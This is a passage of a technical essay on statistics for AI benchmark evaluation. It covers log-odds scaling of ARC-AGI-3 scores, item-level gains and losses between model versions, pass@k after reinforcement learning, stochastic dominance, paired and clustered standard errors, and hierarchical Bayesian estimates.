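Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, rose through most of this range in about half a year. People can solve all of its environments, so its ceiling doesn't have the problem that the SWE-bench audits found. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored close to zero. The scores in the table come from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September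 2026). The log-odds treat each score as a success rate.

| Model and date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at the March release | 0.50% | −5.29 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 24 | 30.16% | −0.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, Standard harness | 62.7% | 0.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | 6.91 |

Progress looks steady in percentage points, with a gain of about 30 by July and another 33 by September, but in log-odds the first gain is more than three times the second. Neither scale shows whether progress slowed over the summer. The start of the first gain would have been easy to miss, because a rise from 0.5% to 1% would barely have shown on a chart even though it would have doubled the success rate.

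The two September scores come from the same model on the same day. The foundation calls the scaffold around a model a harness, and the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material available to it while it works. Changing the harness added 6.4 log-odds units, more than the 5.8 between Opus 4.6 in March and Astra on the Standard harness. The 6.4 figure is approximate, because a score that rounds to 99.9% could have log-odds from 6.5 to 7.6.

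The Standard harness, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like measure, is better for comparing generations. A successor to Astra could improve by up to 37 points with the Standard harness, but by only a tenth of a point with the Provider Adapter.

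## Changes across test items and repeated attempts

A model's average score can rise even if it fails many of the items its predecessor solved, as long as it gains more on other items. Published scores give only an upper limit on these losses. If two models attempt each item once, the share of items lost can't exceed the smaller of the older model's score and the newer model's failure rate. GPT-5 failed only 6.6% of the problems in HumanEval, so at most 6.6% could be problems that GPT-4 had solved. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol's 39.9% and GPT-6 Astra's 59.1% add up to only 99%, so in principle Astra could have failed every task that Sol solved. That is very unlikely, but ruling it out would require results for individual tasks.

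### Two updates, item by item

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) counted gains and losses separately for two updates of small open models, Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (both with 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) to Qwen 3 (8 billion, with its step-by-step thinking mode turned off). Each model attempted 2,000 items ten times each. The items came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, and were divided equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Llama's average score rose by 1.6 points, from 37.0% to 38.6%, and Qwen's by 2.8 points, from 44.9% to 47.7%.

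To separate real changes from luck, Cacioli used the reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax introduced in 1991 to judge whether an individual therapy patient had improved. The calculation begins with *p*, the share of the ten attempts at an item that succeed. It then needs the reliability *r*, which measures how well one half of the attempts predicts the other. Cacioli split the ten attempts at random into two groups of five, correlated the two sets of success rates across items, and corrected for the smaller number of attempts in each half. The median of 1,000 such splits was 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1. The reliability and the standard deviation of *p* across items give each model's standard error of measurement:

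SEM = SD(*p*) × √(1 − *r*).

This error was 0.058 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1. The error of the difference between them is √(0.058² + 0.062²), or 0.085, and the index for an item is

RCI = (*p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub>) / error of the difference.

An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. If Llama 3 solved an item three times in ten and Llama 3.1 solved it six times, the index is 0.3/0.085, or 3.5, so the item reliably improved. The smallest change in success rate that counts is 0.167 for Llama and 0.107 for Qwen. Success rates from ten attempts move in steps of 0.1, so in both cases an item must gain or lose at least two correct answers to count.

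Cacioli excluded items that both versions failed every time or both passed every time. These items made up more than half the benchmark.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average score | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Items excluded | 1,048 (52.4%) | 1,348 (67.4%) |
| Items analysed | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 321 (33.7%) | 306 (46.9%) |
| No reliable change | 361 (37.9%) | 92 (14.1%) |
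| Reliably deteriorated | 270 (28.4%) | 254 (39.0%) |

Improvements outnumbered deteriorations by only 51 items for Llama and 52 for Qwen. The gains and losses in success rate also largely offset each other. The success rate of an analysed item changed by 0.31 on average for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. Averaged over all 2,000 items, Llama's gains added about 8.2 points to its score and its losses removed 6.6, leaving the 1.6 points that a leaderboard would show. Qwen's gains added about 12.3 points and its losses removed 9.5. Luck inflates all four figures somewhat, but it can't explain most of Qwen's changes. Among the Qwen items that changed reliably, the median change in success rate was 0.9.

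The losses were concentrated in different subjects for each model. Llama 3.1 had more improvements than deteriorations in law, economics and psychology, but only 0.66 improvements for each deterioration in physics. It would probably have been a worse physics tutor than its predecessor, despite its higher average score. Qwen's weak subject was law, with 0.80 improvements for each deterioration.

Comparing a single attempt per item would have measured these changes poorly. Cacioli also ran both Llama versions once at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output at each step. This comparison flagged 329 items as changed, but 83 of them had not changed reliably, and it missed 179 of the 425 items that had changed reliably.

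### How much of the change is luck

Cacioli's study reports inconsistent counts of changed items for Llama. The counts in its table add up to 591 items, or 29.6% of the benchmark, but the study also reports 21.3%, or 426 items, and uses this smaller figure in several later calculations. The Qwen counts are consistent, at 560 items, or 28%. With either Llama count, most items on the full benchmark showed no reliable change.

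The index also applies one standard error to every item in a pair, although chance affects some items more than others. Suppose both versions would solve an item half the time. The difference between two sets of ten attempts then has a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 0.22, and the sets will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. All of those differences would count as reliable under the index. Cacioli considers the single error cautious, because estimating it separately for each level of difficulty increased the number of reliable changes. That result is hard to reconcile with the calculation for items of medium difficulty, so the number of small changes counted as reliable is probably too high, especially for Llama.

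As a further check, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the improvements and deteriorations in each shuffle. Qwen's 306 improvements exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts (299). Its 254 deteriorations did not, and Cacioli concludes that chance could have produced that number.

This doesn't mean that the 254 items stayed the same. Swapping the labels on an item turns an improvement into a deterioration of equal size, so the test shows only whether one direction is more common than the other. If a coin toss decided the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changes, the 95th percentile for the count in either direction would be about 299, which matches the reported threshold. The two counts can't both exceed 299, because they add up to 560. For Llama, Cacioli reports that both counts exceeded a threshold of 229, but that is the threshold for 426 changes. For the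 591 changes in the table, the threshold would be about 315, and only the improvements would exceed it.

Regression to the mean explains part of the pattern. Of the 454 analysed items that Llama 3 solved at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Of the 187 it solved at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. An item near zero has little room to fall, and some items start there only by chance. Cacioli argues that regression would affect all subjects alike and therefore can't explain why Llama declined in physics and Qwen in law. But scores have more room to fall in a subject where the older model had many high-scoring items, so regression could also produce some of the difference between subjects.

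Two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also provide limited evidence about frontier models, and Cacioli leaves open whether larger models behave the same way. The closest evidence on a frontier model is older and gives only overall accuracy on a task. Cacioli cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. If the items were the same both times, GPT-4 must have gone from right to wrong on at least 33% of them, but the overall scores don't show how many others improved.

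Evaluators who run every task several times, as Artificial Analysis did on Terminal-Bench 4.0, already collect the data for an item-level comparison. Cacioli recommends at least three attempts per item, which would give a reliability of 0.90. This figure is high mainly because the items vary so much in difficulty. Three attempts are enough to rank items by difficulty, but not to show that a particular item's success rate has risen from 50% to 70%.

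### The average attempt and the best of many

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at an item succeeds. If a model solves an item with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this number over its items, and pass@1 is the ordinary average score.

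On a hypothetical ten-item test, Model A solves each item 10% of the time, while Model B always solves four items and never solves the other six.

| Attempts per item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 40% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 40% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 40% |

If Model B is the successor to Model A, the average score has risen by 30 points and the best-of-50 result has fallen by almost 60. Four items went from 10% to 100%, and six went from 10% to zero. A reliable change index based on ten attempts per item would nearly always detect the four gains but would usually miss the six losses, because it detects a loss only when the number of correct answers falls by at least two, and Model A averages only one per item.

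In practice, evaluators estimate pass@k by running more attempts than they need. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With two successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

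*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) connects this measure to the distribution of success rates over items. It uses Cover@τ, the share of items that a model solves with probability τ or higher, and proves that pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, weighted by *k*(1 − τ)<sup>*k*−1</sup>. All thresholds count equally with one attempt, but with 50 attempts, 99.5% of the weight falls on thresholds below 10%, where Model A covers every item and Model B covers four in ten. As *k* grows, pass@k approaches the share of items that the model has any chance of solving.

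By the same relation, two models' pass@k curves can't cross if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as the other's at every threshold. That model's success rates then stochastically dominate the other's, and its pass@k is at least as high for every *k*. The Cover@τ curves of models A and B cross once, at a threshold of 10%, and their pass@k curves also cross once, between four and five attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses a count of sign changes to bound how many times two pass@k curves can cross.

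### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

Real models can follow the pattern of A and B. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems in a subject such as maths or programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. They tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six maths benchmarks, which ranged from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to the American competition AIME. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't had further training. They also tested models on programming and on maths problems with pictures.

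The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores over one training run. The scores come from 821 olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH that Yue and colleagues kept out of training.

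| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. Pass@256 hardly changed during those steps but fell by 5.2 points overall, more than the 95% margin of about 4.6 points for two independent sets of 821 items. The fall on MATH500 is only four problems and could be chance.

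The decline wasn't universal. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three of the trained models slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test items, and all six did so on MATH500. The evidence for a loss is therefore stronger for long training than for reinforcement learning in general.

The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a selection of coding problems, the trained model lost four that its starting model had solved and gained one. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones. By contrast, they found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts.

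### Replications and contrary results

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *The Invisible Leash?* when they checked which questions had a verified solution before and after training. Across the models they tested, more questions lost all their verified solutions than gained a first one.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and four benchmarks. With REINFORCE, a standard training algorithm, pass@1 rose on all four, but pass@256 fell by 4.2 points on MATH-500, 9.8 on OlympiadBench, 8.5 on MinervaMath and 3.3 (a single problem) on AIME 2025. Longer training again caused most of the decline in pass@256. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256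 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the choice of problems. During training, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds, a reasonable estimate of the model's success rate on that problem is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 so close to 100% that more training can't raise it. Training on such problems still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often and can make it worse at other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had failed all eight times, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

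They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more stopped being solvable. Individual changes are hard to interpret because they can arise by chance. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and would probably solve it in another 256 attempts without any training. Chance can produce apparent losses in the same way.

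Chen and colleagues propose a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. It raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points on the four benchmarks, and pass@256 was never below the base model's. This is good evidence that training needn't reduce pass@256, but weaker evidence that training can raise it. Three of the four changes in pass@256 were under half a point, and the fourth, a 10-point gain on AIME 2025, came from three problems.

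*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose its most likely output, but got right after training. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29, with a success rate of 23.5% per attempt. This supports Yue and colleagues on easy problems, but the paper also reports a modest improvement in reasoning after sustained training and a much larger effect from putting answers in the expected format.

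Other researchers have reported gains even with many attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, cite a study of the model AceReason-Nemotron that found significant improvements at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on recent coding problems. They also cite *ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues, which found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also some loss in pass@k. One explanation they report is that earlier experiments used a single subject and stopped too soon. But Yue and colleagues found larger losses after longer training on maths alone, so the variety of problems may matter more than the number of training steps. Most of this research uses models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

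### Ability or lucky guesses

Model A solved each of its ten items 10% of the time. On a test with ten options per question, such as MMLU-Pro, a model that guessed at random would get the same results, including 99.5% at pass@50. Pass@k at large *k* is therefore almost useless for measuring ability on a multiple-choice test.

Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k scores on tests with numerical answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, but its pass@1024 would be 64%. A language model can guess better than that by avoiding implausible numbers.

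Wen and colleagues think guessing explains why base models catch up. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before it) are correct. Another language model judged several times whether each chain was correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up or moved ahead, as Yue and colleagues had found. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was much less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

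Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, they examined problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base and trained models had each solved 25 such problems. The base model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the model could sometimes guess the answers without reasoning. Excluding one unclear case, the base model solved six of the hardest remaining problems, and five of those had a sound solution. Six problems are too few to settle the matter, since the 95% Wilson interval runs from 44% to 97%.

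Their coding results are harder to explain by guessing, because random programs almost never pass a set of tests, and the base models still caught up. Incomplete solutions can sometimes pass, as audits of SWE-bench showed, but that is a different problem from picking the right number by luck.

CoT-Pass@K results depend on the judge and the model. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) applied the metric to newer models on maths problems in Turkish and Portuguese, and found that it provided almost no information beyond ordinary pass@k. Either the newer models rarely reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, or the judge approves nearly any reasoning that ends in a correct answer. The earlier result for Qwen2.5 may still be right, because for that model the metric separates correct answers reached through good reasoning from those reached through bad reasoning.

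The audit also found that allowing longer answers changed pass@64 by more than fifty points, far more than any loss from training reported here. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per answer, while Chen and colleagues allowed only 4,096. A limit that cuts off one model's answers more often than the other's can change where their curves cross.

Cover@τ is a simpler protection against guessing, because an evaluator can set the threshold well above the chance of a lucky answer. With a threshold of 20% on the ten-item test, Model A scores zero and Model B 40%. But a high threshold also excludes rare but genuine successes, which matter when a reliable checker is available. On FrontierMath Erdős, where a computer verifies each proof, one success in a thousand attempts still solves an open problem. Someone who asks a model a medical question once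 has no such checker, so pass@1 is the relevant score for them.

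## Statistical methods for comparing two distributions

Cover@τ compares two models at every threshold instead of reducing each to one average. Statisticians compare groups the same way, such as two generations of models. In an invented example, five older models score 20, 40, 55, 60 and 90%, and five newer ones score 50, 60, 65, 70 and 85%. The table shows five common measures calculated from these scores.

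| Measure | Question | Newer models against older |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile differences | How much higher is each part of the distribution? | +30, +20, +10, +10 and −5 points |
| First-order dominance | Are the newer models at least as good at every quantile? | No |
| Second-order dominance | Is the average of the weakest models at least as high, however many it includes? | Yes |
| Probability of superiority | How often does a random newer model beat a random older one? | 70% of the time |
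| Interquartile mean | How far apart are the middle parts of the distributions? | +13.3 points |

### Quantile differences and first-order dominance

If *Q*(*q*) is the score at quantile *q*, the quantile difference is

Δ(*q*) = *Q*<sub>new</sub>(*q*) − *Q*<sub>old</sub>(*q*).

The average of this difference over all quantiles equals the difference between the means. In the example, the five differences add up to 65 points, so their average is 13. A uniform gain of 13 points would have produced the same average, but here most of the gain is among the weakest models, and the best newer model scores below the best older one. A quantile difference compares scores at the same rank. The weakest newer model scores 30 points more than the weakest older one, but the two may be otherwise unrelated models from different developers.

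First-order stochastic dominance requires every quantile difference to be zero or positive. In terms of *F*(*x*), the share of models that score *x* or less, the newer generation dominates if *F*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) ≤ *F*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) for every *x*. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) explains that when this condition holds, anyone who prefers higher scores should prefer the dominant distribution, however much or little they value each extra point. The newer models in the example fail the condition at 85%, because all five score 85% or less and only four of the older ones do. Someone who needs a model that scores above 87% can find one only in the older generation.

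Testing for stochastic dominance adds nothing to a comparison of accuracy when each item is marked right or wrong on a single attempt. Every score is then 0 or 1, so the model with the higher accuracy always dominates. The test becomes informative when items give partial credit or the evaluator runs several attempts per item.

Because a single exception is enough to break first-order dominance, statisticians also use a weaker version called almost stochastic dominance. It allows exceptions if they are small compared with the total difference between the distributions. Nitsure and colleagues measure their size with the violation ratio,

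ε = ∫ max(0, −Δ(*q*))² d*q* / ∫ Δ(*q*)² d*q*,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In the example, the squared differences are 900, 400, 100, 100 and 25, and only the last comes from an exception. The ratio is 25/1,525, or 1.6%. An evaluator who tolerated a ratio of 5% would declare the newer generation dominant and so overlook the fall in the top score. Almost dominance is therefore a reasonable summary of the whole distribution but a poor way to study its top end.

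### Second-order dominance

Second-order dominance compares the average of the lowest scores in each distribution. The newer generation dominates if

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*p*</sup> *Q*<sub>new</sub>(*q*) d*q* ≥ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*p*</sup> *Q*<sub>old</sub>(*q*) d*q*

for every *p* between 0 and 1. When both generations have the same number of models, an evaluator only has to sort the scores and compare running sums. For the older models these are 20, 60, 115, 175 and 265, and for the newer ones 50, 110, 175, 245 and 330. The newer sum is higher at every step, so the condition holds. The five-point loss at the top can't reverse it, because by then the newer models are 70 points ahead.

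If one score distribution second-order dominates another, it is better for anyone who prefers higher scores and is risk-averse, meaning that an extra point matters no more to them at a high score than at a low one. This criterion suits a company that will end up with some model from a generation and mainly wants to avoid a bad one, but not a researcher who will pick the best model and ignore the rest.

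A simpler way to penalise risk is to subtract the standard deviation from the mean, but Nitsure and colleagues point out that this can contradict dominance. Suppose three older models all score 20%, while three newer ones score 20%, 20% and 80%. No quantile has fallen and the highest has risen by 60 points, yet the mean minus the standard deviation falls from 20% to about 12% because the 80% score widens the spread.

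Nitsure and colleagues used stochastic dominance to compare the outputs of language models. They combined eight automatic measures of quality into one score per output and compared the score distributions over 5,000 samples. The quantile curves didn't rank the models clearly, but the averages of the lowest scores separated them much better. One model, Flan-T5, ranked close to last under nearly every method but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure. Its worst outputs were very bad, but mean win rate didn't reflect this because it counts a narrow loss the same as a large one.

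Later work extends dominance tests to several measures at once. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that accounts for how the measures depend on one another, without first merging them into a single number. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) uses a related test to compare decoding strategies, the rules by which a model turns its word probabilities into text. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses dominance as a training target, limiting harmful output by comparing the whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model, instead of limiting only the average. These studies compare single systems or methods, but the definitions apply equally well to generations of models.

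### Probability of superiority

The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly chosen newer model scores higher than a randomly chosen older one, with ties counted as half:

*P* = Pr(new > old) + ½ Pr(new = old).

The ten models form 25 pairs of one newer and one older model. The newer model scores higher in 17 pairs, and both models score 60% in one. Counting the tie as half, *P* is 17.5/25, or 0.70. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither generation tends to score higher.

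The measure is easy to explain and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Converting every score to log-odds would leave *P* at 0.70, because the conversion doesn't change which of two scores is higher. For the same reason, *P* can't show how large an improvement is. If the weakest newer model had scored 41% instead of 50%, *P* would still be 0.70.

Ranking generations by the probability that a random model from one outscores a random model from another can give circular results when there are three or more generations. Suppose the three models in the first generation score 20, 40 and 90%, those in the second 10, 60 and 80%, and those in the third 30, 50 and 70%. Each generation has a mean of 50%. A model from the first generation beats one from the second in five of the nine possible pairs, and the second beats the third, and the third the first, equally often. Stochastic dominance can't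 produce such a circle because it is transitive.

Reinforcement learning researchers use a measure that compares scores within each task, such as a video game, and then averages the comparisons over tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) calls it the probability of improvement. Comparing within tasks prevents a result on an easy game from counting as a win over a result on a hard one. The same approach makes sense for models tested on several benchmarks.

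### Performance profiles and the interquartile mean

Reinforcement-learning researchers, who often have many tasks and only a few runs on each, can compare results with a performance profile. It plots, for every threshold τ, the share of runs that score above τ, which is 1 − *F*(τ). Among the invented models, four in five of the older generation and all of the newer score above 30%. Above 62%, the shares are one in five for the older generation and three in five for the newer, and above 75% they are one in five for both. Only the older generation has a model above 87%, so the profiles cross near the top, the same exception that ruled out first-order dominance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* reports that profiles often cross several times when a benchmark has many tasks, so a strict ranking is rarely possible.

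A plotted profile should show its uncertainty. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) shows it with bands from a stratified bootstrap. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic for each one. A stratified bootstrap draws the same number of runs from every task, so no task is left out by chance.

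The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. A quarter of five models isn't a whole number, but dropping one model from each end leaves averages of 51.7% for the older generation and 65.0% for the newer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends this measure over the median because it has narrower confidence intervals and needs far fewer runs to detect a given improvement, while a few extreme results still can't dominate it. Because it ignores the top quarter, the result would be the same whether the older generation's best model scored 61% or 100%.

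### Paired comparisons on shared items

All these measures treat the scores as exact, although part of each score is due to chance. Comparing two models item by item reduces the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports the size of this reduction across more than 100,000 pairs of models.

Wang distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between attempts at the same question, from data noise, the variation due to the choice of questions. Prediction noise was larger for most pairs of models, so averaging several attempts per question reduces the total noise considerably. The table gives Wang's estimates for two models that each score about 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems.

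| Comparison | Smallest difference significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt per item | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many attempts averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt per item | 8 points |
| Paired, many attempts averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb for most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), when each model attempts each item once. For the fall in the top score from 90% to 85% on 164 items, this gives a standard error of about 2.6 points and a 95% margin of about 5. The unpaired margin was about 7, so with pairing the fall is at the edge of the range of chance rather than well within it.

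An evaluator with item-level results doesn't need the rule of thumb. If *b* is the number of items that only the newer model solved, and *c* the number that only the older one solved, then the difference in scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

SE = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*.

*b* and *c* count only the items that one model solved and the other failed. Suppose the older leading model solved 148 of 164 items and the newer one solved 140. If the newer model lost 12 items and gained four, its fall of 4.9 points is 2.0 standard errors. If it lost 20 and gained 12, the same fall is only 1.4 standard errors. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two published scores alone.

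Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise. In his example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between zero and one. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is certain to get each question either right or wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and sampling more answers per question can no longer reduce the total variance. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the chances are instead spread evenly between one third and one.

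### Clustered items

The paired formula still assumes that the items are independent. MGSM contains the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. Miller measured a standard error of 0.86 points when treating the 2,500 items as independent and 1.62 points when grouping the translations of each problem. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the 2,500 items provide about as much information as 700 independent ones.

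For comparisons between two models, the clustered error uses the differences *d* between their scores on each item. With *d̄* as the average difference,

SE = (1/*n*) × √( Σ<sub>clusters</sub> ( Σ<sub>items in cluster</sub> (*d* − *d̄*) )² ).

The error grows when the differences within a cluster tend to have the same sign, because their sum is large, and shrinks when they cancel out.

A bootstrap can account for clusters by resampling whole groups of items. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of the code they write, resamples entire problems 10,000 times because results for the same problem in different programming languages are correlated. One of its two competitions has only ten problems, so the tests have little power to detect real differences. *PerfArena* compares 78 pairs of models, which would produce about four false positives at the 5% level if all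 the models were equally good. It therefore uses Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) looks for clusters that a benchmark doesn't label by grouping prompts with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Dependence that comes from wording is harder to correct. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, observe that a benchmark usually gives each question a single wording, chosen by its designers, although models are sensitive to wording. If the designers' style happens to suit one model, it can raise that model's score on every item, and resampling the same items would not reveal the effect.

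### Small samples and hierarchical models

Standard error formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation can be poor when there are few results. For example, the newer leader that lost 12 items and gained four was 2.0 standard errors behind, just past the usual threshold. But 16 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 about 7.7% of the time, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level in an exact test.

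Generations often contain few models as well. A permutation test on the ten invented scores uses all 252 ways to divide them into two groups of five. In 96 of these (38%), the group means differ by at least the observed 13 points in either direction. If the ten models are a sample from two larger populations, the scores are therefore weak evidence that the newer population is better. If they are all the models released in the two periods, no such inference is needed, and the only uncertainty is in the scores themselves.

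Hierarchical models can get more information from small samples. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a framework from UK AISI for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The framework groups attempts by item, items by subject area, and all of these by AI model, and it describes the log-odds of success as a sum of effects for these levels. The effects at each level share a common distribution, whose spread is estimated from the data, so the estimate for one group draws partly on the others. This is called partial pooling.

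A simplified version with bell curves shows what pooling does. If the true scores of a generation's models have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and one model scores *s* with standard error SE, the pooled estimate is

μ + (*s* − μ) × σ² / (σ² + SE²).

Suppose μ is 60%, σ is 10 points, and a new model passes nine out of ten tasks. The standard error, calculated at the group mean, is 15.5 points, so the pooled estimate is only about 69%. If the model had passed 90 out of 100 tasks, the estimate would be 84%. Pooling thus removes much of the luck that inflates the best score in a set, but it also lowers the estimate for a model that really is exceptional. Distinguishing an exceptional model from a lucky one takes more data, and without it, conclusions about a generation's best model depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

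*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap over items, a bootstrap over clusters, and hierarchical models. The two methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates, which could make two models look significantly different when they weren't. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning affected performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. This doesn't show that the hierarchical estimates were more accurate, since an estimate that stays close to the group average will be stable even when it is wrong.

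Luettgau and colleagues suggest that evaluators may infer a difference between two models when their 95% intervals don't overlap. This rule is stricter than the usual tests. If both intervals have the same width, the scores must be at least 3.9 standard errors apart, whereas an ordinary unpaired test at the 5% level requires 2.8 and a paired test usually requires less. Overlapping intervals are therefore poor evidence that two models are equal.

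### Why extreme quantiles need more data

The error of an estimated quantile depends on how many models score close to it. For *n* independent models, the standard error at quantile *q* is approximately

SE = √( *q*(1 − *q*) / *n* ) / *f*(*Q*(*q*)),

where *f* is the height of the distribution's curve at that score. Near the top of a bell curve the height is small, so the error is large. The table assumes a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier calculations of expected top scores.

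| Quantile | Standard error with 100 models | Models needed for a margin of ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (median) | 1.9 points | 150 |
| 90% | 2.6 points | 280 |
| 98% | 4.3 points | 800 |
| 99% | 5.6 points | 1,340 |

Estimating the 98% quantile as precisely as the median takes more than five times as many models. The formula behind this estimate is too optimistic for small groups, which may contain no model near the quantile at all. It takes 149 independent models to be 95% sure that at least one reaches the 98% quantile. The median is also uncertain in small groups. Without assuming a shape for the distribution, we can conclude from the five older models only that their population's median lies between 20% and 90%, with 94% confidence.

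### A high quantile as a function of compute

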